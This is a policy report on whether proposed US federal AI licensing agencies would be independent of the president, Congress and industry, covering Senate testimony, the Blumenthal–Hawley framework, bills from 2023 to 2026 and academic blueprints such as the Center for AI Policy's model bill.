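# Independence provisions in US proposals for a federal AI licensing agency

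## What an independent AI licensing agency would be, and who has proposed one

An AI licensing agency is a government body whose permission a company needs to develop, release or operate a covered AI system, and which can later withdraw that permission. No US federal statute creates one. Since 2023, senators, company executives, scholars and think tanks have proposed such a body, and many of them want it to be independent. Independence can mean several things, and how much an agency would have depends on the provisions that set its place in government, who picks and can fire its leaders, and how it is funded.

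Lenhart (2023) recalled in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* that AI ethicists had long talked of an "FDA for AI". The name refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. Interest revived in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the New York University professor Gary Marcus took up the idea before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

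### Licensing as a regulatory tool

Most American companies can sell a new product without government approval and can be held liable later if it causes harm. Under a licensing system, a company needs approval first. For example, a utility may not run a nuclear reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed it. The license carries conditions, inspectors check whether the utility meets them, and the commission can suspend or revoke the license if it doesn't.

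The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in July 2023, has all of these parts, but it covers large online platforms, not AI models. As Lenhart describes it, a platform needs a license once it counts as "dominant". Its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer must then jointly certify each year that it complies with the act. The licensing office can revoke the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that has caused harm and that the company has done nothing to address. Without the threat of revocation, a rich company could ignore the other conditions and treat any fine as a cost of doing business.

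Several weaker tools resemble licensing. With registration, a company tells the government that a product exists. With reporting, it also discloses what it has found out about the product or what has gone wrong. Neither requires an official to approve anything. After-the-fact enforcement leaves the product on the market while the government builds a case, so the public is exposed to it while doubts remain. Licensing instead keeps the product off the market until the agency approves it.

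Much of the recent drafting falls somewhere between. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, nobody may deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, on pain of a fine of at least $1 million a day. That sounds like a license. But the program ends in a report to the developer, the bill sets no pass mark, and nothing in it empowers the secretary of energy to refuse a system that tested badly. It leaves licensing for later: within 360 days the secretary must send Congress recommendations that include licensing requirements. (The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so a slow program might hold up a release anyway. That would turn on whether a developer still waiting in line counts as participating.)

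The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed in December 2024, would go further than testing by giving the government a veto. A developer would evaluate its own model and notify a new office in the Commerce Department, whose head could open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could face ten years in prison. This is a serious power, but it isn't licensing, because developers don't need the office's approval. The bill forbids the deployment only of models that the office has prohibited after a review. That review has to happen before deployment, so the office has no approval it could withdraw once a model is out.

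A mandatory test can be weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built around a compulsory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Underfunding CAISI would therefore weaken the requirement just as a weak statute would.

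An agency that can keep a product worth billions off the market will face pressure from the company, its allies in Congress and quite possibly the president. Independence therefore matters more for such an agency than for an office that only files reports, which nobody needs to pressure.

### Independent of whom, and by what means

An agency can be independent of the president, Congress and the companies it regulates, and it can easily have one kind of independence without the others. Its independence depends mostly on where it sits in the government, how its leaders are appointed and removed, how it is funded, and what conflict-of-interest rules it has.

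An agency's place in the government determines who oversees it. An independent regulatory commission, such as the five-member Federal Communications Commission (FCC), is a federal agency outside the cabinet departments, led by several members with fixed terms. Its design partly insulates it from the president. An office inside a department answers to the department's secretary. Placement can also affect White House regulatory review, in which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, examines an agency's draft rules. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, sends its significant rules there before issuing them.

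A new agency need not be independent, though advocates sometimes conflate the two. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Warren, Graham, Michael Bennet and Peter Welch asked for a new body to oversee technology companies and cited the FDA, the FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as precedents. Only the FCC is an independent commission. The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the FAA is part of the Department of Transportation.

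The president appoints principal officers, such as members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under principal officers, and Congress may let a department head appoint them. Courts treat the SEC's commissioners as a department head for this purpose, and the commissioners appoint the board that oversees company auditors. A party cap limits how many members of a commission may belong to one political party. At the SEC, the limit is three of five. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a commission can act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission needs three, and for about six months in 2017 it had too few members to approve major gas pipelines.

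Of the independence provisions, removal protection has attracted the most litigation. For-cause protection allows the president to dismiss an official only for reasons listed in statute, which for members of the Federal Trade Commission are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. An official who serves at will, such as the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, can be dismissed for any reason or none. On June 29, 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection that independent commissions had relied on.

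An agency's funding depends mostly on Congress. An authorization sets how much Congress may later provide, and an appropriation provides the money. Congress can appropriate money without a current authorization. The FCC's authorization, for example, ran out after fiscal year 2020, and Congress kept appropriating money for it. A self-funded agency gets its money from fees, assessments or another standing source, without a yearly vote of Congress. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself through assessments on those banks.

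Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. They may forbid officials to own shares in a regulated firm, or restrict moves between the agency and the industry. Critics accused the Federal Aviation Administration of capture after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

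Provisions that protect an agency from Congress or the president can leave it more exposed to industry, so calling a clause "more independent" is useful only if one knows from whom. Fees from AI companies would free the agency from the yearly funding vote in Congress, but its payroll would then depend on firms it might have to refuse a license. A president who cannot fire a commissioner for defying the White House also cannot easily fire one who has grown too close to industry. Strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude people with a stake in the outcome, but in frontier AI those are often the people who understand the systems.

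A government can also control AI releases without an independent agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for AI regulation, writes in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. It lacks most features of a license as this report uses the term, because no statute sets the conditions and the administration holds the power directly.

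### The proposals

The clearest calls for licensing AI itself date from 2023. Altman told the senators on May 16 that he supported a new agency for AI. Two days later, Axios reported, Bennet reintroduced a 2022 bill with Welch as co-sponsor and more explicit language on AI. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley, then chair and ranking member of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a framework that Blumenthal's office described in its title as the basis for a "U.S. AI Act". Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Scholars and think tanks have since developed their own proposals, some with licenses and some with lighter regulatory tools.

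Neither of the two commission bills of 2023 would license AI models. Bennet and Welch's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), would create a commission to write rules for digital platforms, including rules on auditing and explaining the algorithms of the most important ones. Its definition of a platform includes services that offer content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes", so it could cover chatbots. Warren and Graham's bill would license platforms based on their size, measured in monthly users and sales. Lenhart thinks its definition of a platform will likely include generative AI tools. Even so, a small company with a dangerous model would not need a license, while a giant online shop would need one even if it had no frontier model. Both bills are still useful to the AI debate because they contain drafted statutory text for a new commission,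 which a framework of a few pages does not.

From late 2024, drafters turned to frontier models (the most capable ones) and away from licensing them. The Romney and Hawley–Blumenthal bills both cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The FRONTIER Act would license outside auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations, through a system with applications, conditions and revocation. These auditors would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers, above $50 million and $1 billion on the same measures, would publish a safety framework and hire an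 independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would license the auditors and also receive registrations and incident reports.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would have developers register a frontier model and give the National Security Agency its weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work, at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The bill's text defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, and sets no computing threshold (U.S. Senate, 2026).

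Three more proposals appeared in the fall of 2026. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles centered on federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

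| Date | Proposal | What it would license or review | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman and Marcus testimony | Powerful AI models | **Licensing** or prior approval | Testimony only |
| May 2023 | Bennet–Welch, S. 1671 | Digital platforms | Rulemaking commission | Lapsed January 2025 |
| July 2023 | Warren–Graham | Dominant platforms | **Licensing**, but of platforms | Lapsed January 2025 |
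| Sept. 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | General-purpose and high-risk AI | **Licensing** | Framework, not a bill |
| 2023 onward | Academic and think-tank blueprints | Mostly frontier models | Mixed; some **licensing** | Published papers |
| Dec. 2024 | Romney and others, S. 5616 | Models above 10^26 operations | Review with a veto | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Sept. 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Systems above 10^26 operations | Mandatory testing | Referred to Senate committee |
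| July 2026 | Warner, S. 5061 | Models with high-risk capabilities | Registration and early access | Introduced in Senate |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Large frontier developers | Audits and reports; licenses auditors only | Referred to House committees |
| Sept. 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Unsafe models | Duty of care, power to block | Draft |
| Sept. 2026 | Sanders–Casar | Superintelligence | Ban, new department | Unveiled September 23 |
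| Oct. 2026 | Cantwell principles | AI models | Federal testing | Principles, not a bill |

None of these proposals was close to passing in the fall. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their testing bill, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November election, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) lists it as pending there. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of its bills not enacted by then will lapse.

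## What the 2023 Senate witnesses and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework asked for

Much of the support for an independent AI licensing agency goes back to three hearings Blumenthal and Hawley held in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology in 2023. The witnesses discussed at length what an agency should do but said very little about what would make it independent, and the framework the two senators published that September added little on this point.

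### The hearing of May 16

Altman opened by suggesting licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability, but he didn't say who would issue the licenses. The idea of an agency came up during questioning, when Graham compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether Congress should create a body that could grant and revoke licenses. Altman agreed that it should.

Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman first proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the license if necessary. Second, he proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he proposed audits by experts who work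 for neither the company nor the agency.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether other people would be qualified. Altman, a future license applicant, offered to send recommendations. The exchange was lighthearted and it would be unfair to read much into it, but it was the closest anyone at the hearing came to discussing who would lead the agency. Altman didn't say where the agency would sit in the government, how it would be funded, who would appoint its head or whether the president could fire that person.

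He was more specific about which models would need a license. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing used in training, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. That is probably a better measure of danger, but it also leaves more to the agency's judgment. Companies would have good reason to pressure whoever makes that judgment, since it determines which of them need a license.

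Marcus was the only witness to say much about the agency's place in government. He told Senator Dick Durbin that existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could do part of the job, but that the country probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization" because the risks were numerous, there was too much for part-time regulators to follow, and the work needed coordinating. He wanted a review like the FDA's before a product reached 100 million people, and an agency that monitored the product afterwards and could recall it. To get a license, a company would have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, which outside scientists would judge.

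Neither of Marcus's models is independent of the president, since cabinet secretaries serve at will and the FDA belongs to a cabinet department. He may have meant only that the agency should have high rank, and he said more than once that he was no expert on agency design. He was concerned instead with independence from industry. He wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, and he named regulatory capture when Senator Welch asked about the perils of an agency.

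Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for what she called precision regulation. Congress would write rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and existing regulators would enforce them. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she answered "I don't think so", though she said some AI tools might need a license. Her main reason was that she didn't want the debate over an agency to delay existing regulators, who had already said they could act in their own fields.

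Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency, she said "absolutely", so IBM was not simply opposed to one. Nobody raised the point that if existing regulators oversee AI, as she proposed, each use gets only as much independent oversight as its regulator can provide. In 2023 the law protected the members of the FTC from dismissal without cause, but not the head of the FDA.

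The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency that day. Welch was the one who spoke of an "independent commission". He compared AI to the railroads and to Wall Street before Congress created commissions to regulate them. He told the witnesses that two of the three had endorsed such a commission, but Altman and Marcus had endorsed an agency, and neither had said it should be a commission or independent of anyone in government.

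The senators worried more that an agency would lack resources or be captured by industry. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He thought government regulation had five failures for every success. Hawley said agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation.

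I would not dismiss Hawley's alternative on grounds of speed alone.

 

Lawsuits don't depend on the regulator's independence, because a court will hear an injured person's case whoever runs the agency. But someone has to be injured first, which is a serious drawback if the feared harm is a biological attack.

### The July and September hearings

The second hearing, on July 25, is in a separate volume with the same main title, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, with some tests run by outside experts and government specialists. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency should be in charge. He cared more about timing, because he expected AI to be able to help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and he wanted restraints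 in place by 2025 or 2026. He also asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, arguing that a regulator that cannot measure a risk can only be a "rubber stamp".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had no doubt the country needed an agency. He expected AI to eventually account for most of US economic output, and thought an industry of that size needed an overall regulator. But he said no agency could match the companies' resources. By his figures, about $10 billion a month was going into startups working on human-level AI, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget.

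Russell proposed making companies carry the burden of proof. If a system broke one of a short list of rules, such as a ban on helping terrorists build biological weapons, its developer would have to take it off the market until the developer could show that this would never happen again. Companies would have a strong reason to pay for the safety research themselves. A poorly funded agency would benefit because it wouldn't have to work out why a system had failed, but it would still need enough money to discover the failure and enough backing to order the recall.

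Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, gave two reasons for a single agency. He said that someone must be able to update the rules, because legislators can't predict which ones AI will need in a few years, and that the United States needs one voice when it deals with other countries. He also proposed nonprofit laboratories to research defenses against rogue AI, spread across several allied countries in case one of the governments "isn't democratic anymore". This proposal was about research, not licensing, but no other witness in May or July came as close to asking what happens when the government itself is the problem. Having laboratories in allied countries would do little to protect an American licensing official from White House pressure.

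In their spoken remarks, none of the six witnesses at these two hearings mentioned removing the agency's leaders, and they said little about the other provisions.

| Witness | New agency? | Where it would sit | Who would lead it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Nothing said | Offered to recommend people | Nothing said |
| Marcus | Yes | Cabinet level | Nothing said | Wanted funds for safety research |
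| Montgomery | Not at first; later open to one | Existing regulators | Nothing said | Agreed that regulators lacked resources |
| Amodei | No preference | New or existing agency | Nothing said | Wanted funds for NIST and testing research |
| Russell | Yes | Nothing said | Nothing said | Said no agency could match industry |
| Bengio | Yes, a single one | Nothing said | Nothing said | Wanted far more spent on safety |

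Blumenthal said in July that he had come to favor "some kind of regulatory agency", which should also invest in research on countermeasures. He cared less about whether Congress called it an administration or an office than about its enforcement power and resources. He had also moved closer to Hawley's view on capture, saying that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate and that private lawsuits are a good check on that.

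Microsoft's May 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*, called for licensing highly capable models and the data centers that run them, and argued that a new government agency would be best placed to administer the rules. Under the proposal, existing regulators and courts would keep most of the responsibility for particular applications.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended much the same division of labor at the third hearing, on September 12. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he asks for licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for "an agency that is independent", though he doesn't explain in his opening statement whom it should be independent from. He thought licensing was necessary in some cases but not enough on its own. Drug approval, for example, should in his view stay with the FDA, so every agency that enforces the law would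 have to learn to assess AI. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was more cautious. He could accept stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, but stressed that existing law already covered many uses.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned the senators against "half measures" such as audits, assessments and certifications. He said these are necessary but that industry turns them into box-checking exercises. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems, ban some practices, such as emotion recognition, and ask whether certain systems should exist. If he is right, even an agency independent of both the White House and the industry could achieve little under a statute that only let it check paperwork.

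### The framework's "independent oversight body"

Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework a few days before the September hearing. Under its one-paragraph section on licensing, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents to qualify for a license. The oversight body could audit license applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general with their own powers. It would also report on AI's economic effects and keep a public database of models and incidents. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue, an idea Hawley had raised in May.

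The paragraph's heading calls for a licensing regime, but its first sentence requires companies only to "register" with the body. It does not explicitly give the body power to refuse or revoke a license. A power to refuse is a fair inference, since conditions on a license make little sense if a company can fail them and still get one. Graham and Altman had both said explicitly in May that the agency must be able to take a license away, but Blumenthal and Hawley left that out.

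The text from Senator Blumenthal's office calls the body independent but includes only one concrete provision for its independence. Personnel must be subject to "strong conflict of interest rules" to limit capture and the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. The text does not specify where the body would sit, who would appoint its leaders, how they could be removed or how Congress would fund it.

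The senators most likely used "independent" to mean independent of the AI companies. This reading fits the conflict-of-interest sentence and how people used the word at the time. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that "independent experts," meaning people from outside the company, should validate a company's safety work. Speakers at the hearings also often referred to independent audits and independent scientists.

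"Independent" could also mean that the body would be separate from existing agencies. Montgomery used the word roughly this way in May, when she returned to "the question of whether we need an independent agency" after Graham had asked her whether there should be an agency at all. In this sense, a new office would count as independent even if the president could fire its head at will.

A lawyer would probably think first of an independent regulatory commission like the FCC, which is what Welch meant. The framework doesn't suggest a commission or rule one out. The word "body" is loose enough to cover even a nonprofit corporation with public powers, like the board that oversees company auditors.

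The framework's silence on removal protections is defensible, because they would not be expected in a one-page outline that also specifies no penalties and doesn't define high risk. Blumenthal told the September hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship", had circulated the framework to get comments, and hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Smith praised it for leaving questions open "by design". There was also a political reason to be vague, since senators who disagree about how far to insulate an agency from the president can all support an "independent" one.

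The senators can be criticized for putting independence in the heading and making it a central part of their offer, then including a sentence on conflicts of interest but none on the president or the budget. The omission of funding is particularly odd because Blumenthal had warned in May that companies would outrun an agency without resources, and had said in July that the resources mattered more than the agency's name. If Congress created the agency in these words and added nothing, the agency would depend on yearly appropriations, and courts would normally presume that the president could dismiss its head. When the two senators did write a bill, in 2025, they gave its testing program to the Department of Energy, which is led by a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will.

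Blumenthal and Hawley clearly endorsed a licensing body with strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Their framework is short, which is a good enough reason for the missing detail, but people who cite it as a bipartisan endorsement of an independent commission are reading in a good deal that it leaves out.

### Would licensing protect the companies that asked for it?

Durbin remarked in May that he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". An obvious explanation is that they expected to benefit. License applicants would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers, and much of that cost is the same for large and small companies. OpenAI or Google could afford it, but a startup might not be able to. A licensing agency could therefore protect the leading companies from competition, which would leave the public with less choice and might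 not improve safety.

Marcus warned of a regime that amounts to greenwashing, in which nothing really changes except that "we just keep out the little players". Altman raised the same danger. He proposed requiring licenses only for the most capable models, so that open-source developers, researchers and new companies could carry on under lighter rules. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

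This is a reasonable reply for a startup that builds an application on somebody else's model. It is weaker for a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because such a company must eventually cross the threshold and will face the full cost of a license just as it becomes a serious competitor. But Altman pointed out that few companies have the resources to train frontier models, and applying for a license is likely to cost little compared with the computing. The threshold doesn't help much with open models either. Amodei explained in July that a developer who releases a model in an uncontrolled way can no longer monitor its use or cut off a user, so it's hard to see what revoking a license would achieve then.

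The bigger risk seems to be that the companies would write the tests. In May Altman offered the senators a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, as well as the names of people who could run the agency. Some reliance on the companies is unavoidable, since they know most about their own systems. But an agency that took both its standards and its leaders from OpenAI would find it hard to refuse OpenAI a license, and harder still to notice a danger that OpenAI's tests had missed. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help with the choice of leaders, but the agency would also need the money and expertise to develop its own tests.

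The companies' request for licensing doesn't make it a bad idea. A company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public, as airlines do from safety regulation. But the companies' support isn't good evidence that the rule is strict. Blumenthal said in May that industries often tell Congress they favor rules and then oppose every actual rule.

### How the executives' positions changed

Altman's support for licensing lasted less than two years. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be disastrous, and he favored a light-touch federal framework instead. When Welch asked him in 2023 about the perils of an agency, the first one Altman named was that it might slow American industry and let China get ahead. By 2025 he evidently gave that worry more weight. He was also addressing a Congress and an administration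 much less inclined to regulate, and it's hard to know how far that influenced him.

Altman's reversal counts somewhat against the theory that licensing was a scheme to protect incumbents. OpenAI was still a leading company in 2025, so if a license requirement would have kept its rivals out, Altman had good reason to keep asking for one. But he may have concluded that the rivals who mattered, such as Google, could get a license as easily as OpenAI.

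In 2023 Amodei asked for testing and left the choice of institution to Congress. In November 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would apply at an earlier stage than most licensing proposals, which concentrate on release, but like the veto in the Romney bill, it falls short of licensing.

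David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. There is no regulator yet, so the charge is presumably that Anthropic wants Congress to write rules that suit it. This is somewhat plausible for the assessments and outside testing, which would be easier for a company that already does such work. It is much less plausible for the waiting period, which would hold back whichever company had the strongest model and let its competitors use the two or three months to catch up.

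## What academic and think-tank blueprints specify

Legal scholars were proposing federal AI regulators well before the Senate hearings. In 2016 Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would face strict liability for any harm, while makers of certified systems would have only limited liability. Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) went further and would have let a regulator keep some algorithms off the market until it approved them. In 2020 Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, proposed a digital platform agency in a Harvard paper with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman. Their agency would have worked out enforceable codes of conduct with the companies instead of licensing them. Wheeler seems to have kept to that view when the debate turned to AI, since the title of a 2024 essay he wrote for the Brookings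 Institution begins "Licensing AI Is Not the Answer".

Blueprints from 2023 onward cover tests and permits in much more detail than who would run the agency, who could fire its leaders and who would pay for it. Some scholars argue against creating such an agency at all.

### Licensing by a regulator yet to be chosen

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made a detailed case for licensing two months after Altman's testimony. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper proposed that the government help develop safety standards, get enough information from companies to apply them, and enforce them with tools that could become stricter as the risks grew.

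The mildest tool is voluntary certification, which the paper says would probably not be enough for frontier models. A stricter one is a supervisory authority, a regulator that can demand documents, inspect sites, order audits, fine companies and publicly name those that break the rules. In extreme cases, it could shut a company out of the market. The paper's example is a developer that ignores explicit instructions to stop releasing models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage.

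The strictest tool is a license, which a developer would need to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps also to develop one. A license for deployment alone might come too late, because somebody could steal or leak the model before release. Companies also use models internally and test them with small groups long before launch, and some models may never go on sale. The government already controls some dangerous work at the development stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before a test flight, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspections.

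Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. This condition is sensible, but it requires someone to decide when the danger has grown enough to justify licensing.

The regulator would also need to use a lot of judgment once the system was running. If tests find no severe risk in a model but leave notable doubt, the paper suggests limiting the sharing of its weights and monitoring it closely, perhaps for 12 months, before anyone treats it as safe. A company that wanted to publish the weights sooner would have a strong incentive to ask political allies for help. The paper recommends tests that rely as little as possible on the evaluator's judgment, which would make it harder for an official to slant the results. It acknowledges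 that the tests available in 2023 were at an early stage and lacked many of the qualities it recommends.

The paper does not say which new or existing agency would be the best regulator, though a footnote calls the question very important. Another footnote lists measures against regulatory capture: involving many interest groups in rulemaking, relying on independent experts, regularly reassessing the rules, making former regulators wait before they work for regulated companies, and rotating staff between roles. These measures all guard against industry influence, and would not protect the agency from a president who wanted a license granted or a Congress that cut its budget.

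Rotation could backfire because an official who changes jobs every two years has less time to learn how a company's systems work, as well as less time to grow close to the company. The authors themselves warn that a regulator with too little expertise becomes dependent on what companies tell it, which is one way capture happens.

*Certified Safe* (2024) aims to provide the full schematic for approval regulation that its author found missing from earlier work. The author counts Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, among the supporters of licensing. Matheny had told senators that models should come with security guarantees before deployment. The paper proposes two gates, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. The first lets the regulator stop a dangerous project before the developer has spent most of the money, when refusing is politically easier. Having two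 gates also gives the company two occasions to apply pressure.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went further than the academics and drafted a statute. In its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the group had already praised that framework and asked for numerical thresholds and a fast track for harmless systems, but it adopted the phrase "independent oversight body" without saying who should lead or fund the body. According to its *Release* (2024), the group's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with powers that include issuing permits and acting in emergencies.

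The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Systems of low concern would face no restrictions, while developers of medium-concern systems would register their training plans and test the systems every month. High-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. A company that substantially changed its model or its user base would have to apply again. The agency would have 30 months to write deployment requirements for systems of extremely high concern.

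Under the bill, the president would appoint a single administrator with the Senate's consent. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz worried about the revolving door but thought these rules might be too harsh. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of normal base salary in many jobs. This would help it recruit, though probably not enough to outbid OpenAI.

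The agency would also have a deputy administrator for the public interest. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, welcomed having a second person inside the agency with legal standing to contest a head who was not cautious enough. This is one of the bill's better ideas, because outsiders usually learn too little about a permit decision to challenge it, and a deputy would see the file. Robins feared, however, that confidentiality rules could hinder the deputy. The deputy would also need some protection from the administrator to be effective.

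**Removal.** Mowshowitz's account of the bill mentions no clause on removing the administrator, though he skipped what he took for standard boilerplate. A clause would hardly have mattered. The president could dismiss the administrator at will without one, and the administration could have challenged one by citing a 2020 ruling in which the Supreme Court refused to let Congress protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from such dismissal. The choice of a single head therefore gave up most of the agency's protection from the president, two years before Slaughter took that protection away from commissions as well.

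The administrator would appoint people as "AI judges," and a random panel of three would decide each permit application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A company could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Random selection would stop a company or a White House aide from steering a case to a friendly judge, but it would not help much if one administrator had picked all the judges for their loyalty.

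The panels would score applications instead of checking them against fixed requirements. They could weigh an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. Mowshowitz saw that this could let the government refuse a permit to a company that had annoyed it, and gave Elon Musk as an example. He also saw the case for discretion, since a company determined to evade the spirit of the rules can usually satisfy the letter. The account doesn't specify who can fire the panels, which matters more the more discretion they have.

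He also thought the appeals process guarded against the wrong kind of error. It would give a company that lost further chances, but the agency's worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model. The public-interest deputy might partly correct this.

**Fees.** Applicants would pay a fee, but research, fast-track and open-source projects would be exempt, and small businesses would get support. The bill gives no amounts. Mowshowitz wrote that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. If Congress agreed and kept fees low, they could not cover a staff of well-paid experts, and the agency would need yearly appropriations for the rest.

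Congress normally has 60 days to consider a major rule before it takes effect. The bill would let the administrator skip the wait by finding that delay would leave a major security risk uncontained, though Congress could still reject the rule afterwards. An agency normally may not reissue a rejected rule in "substantially the same" form, but the bill would treat a rule as different if one material threshold or consequence changed by 20%. For example, if Congress rejected a rule with a $10 million fine, the agency could reissue it with an $8 million fine.

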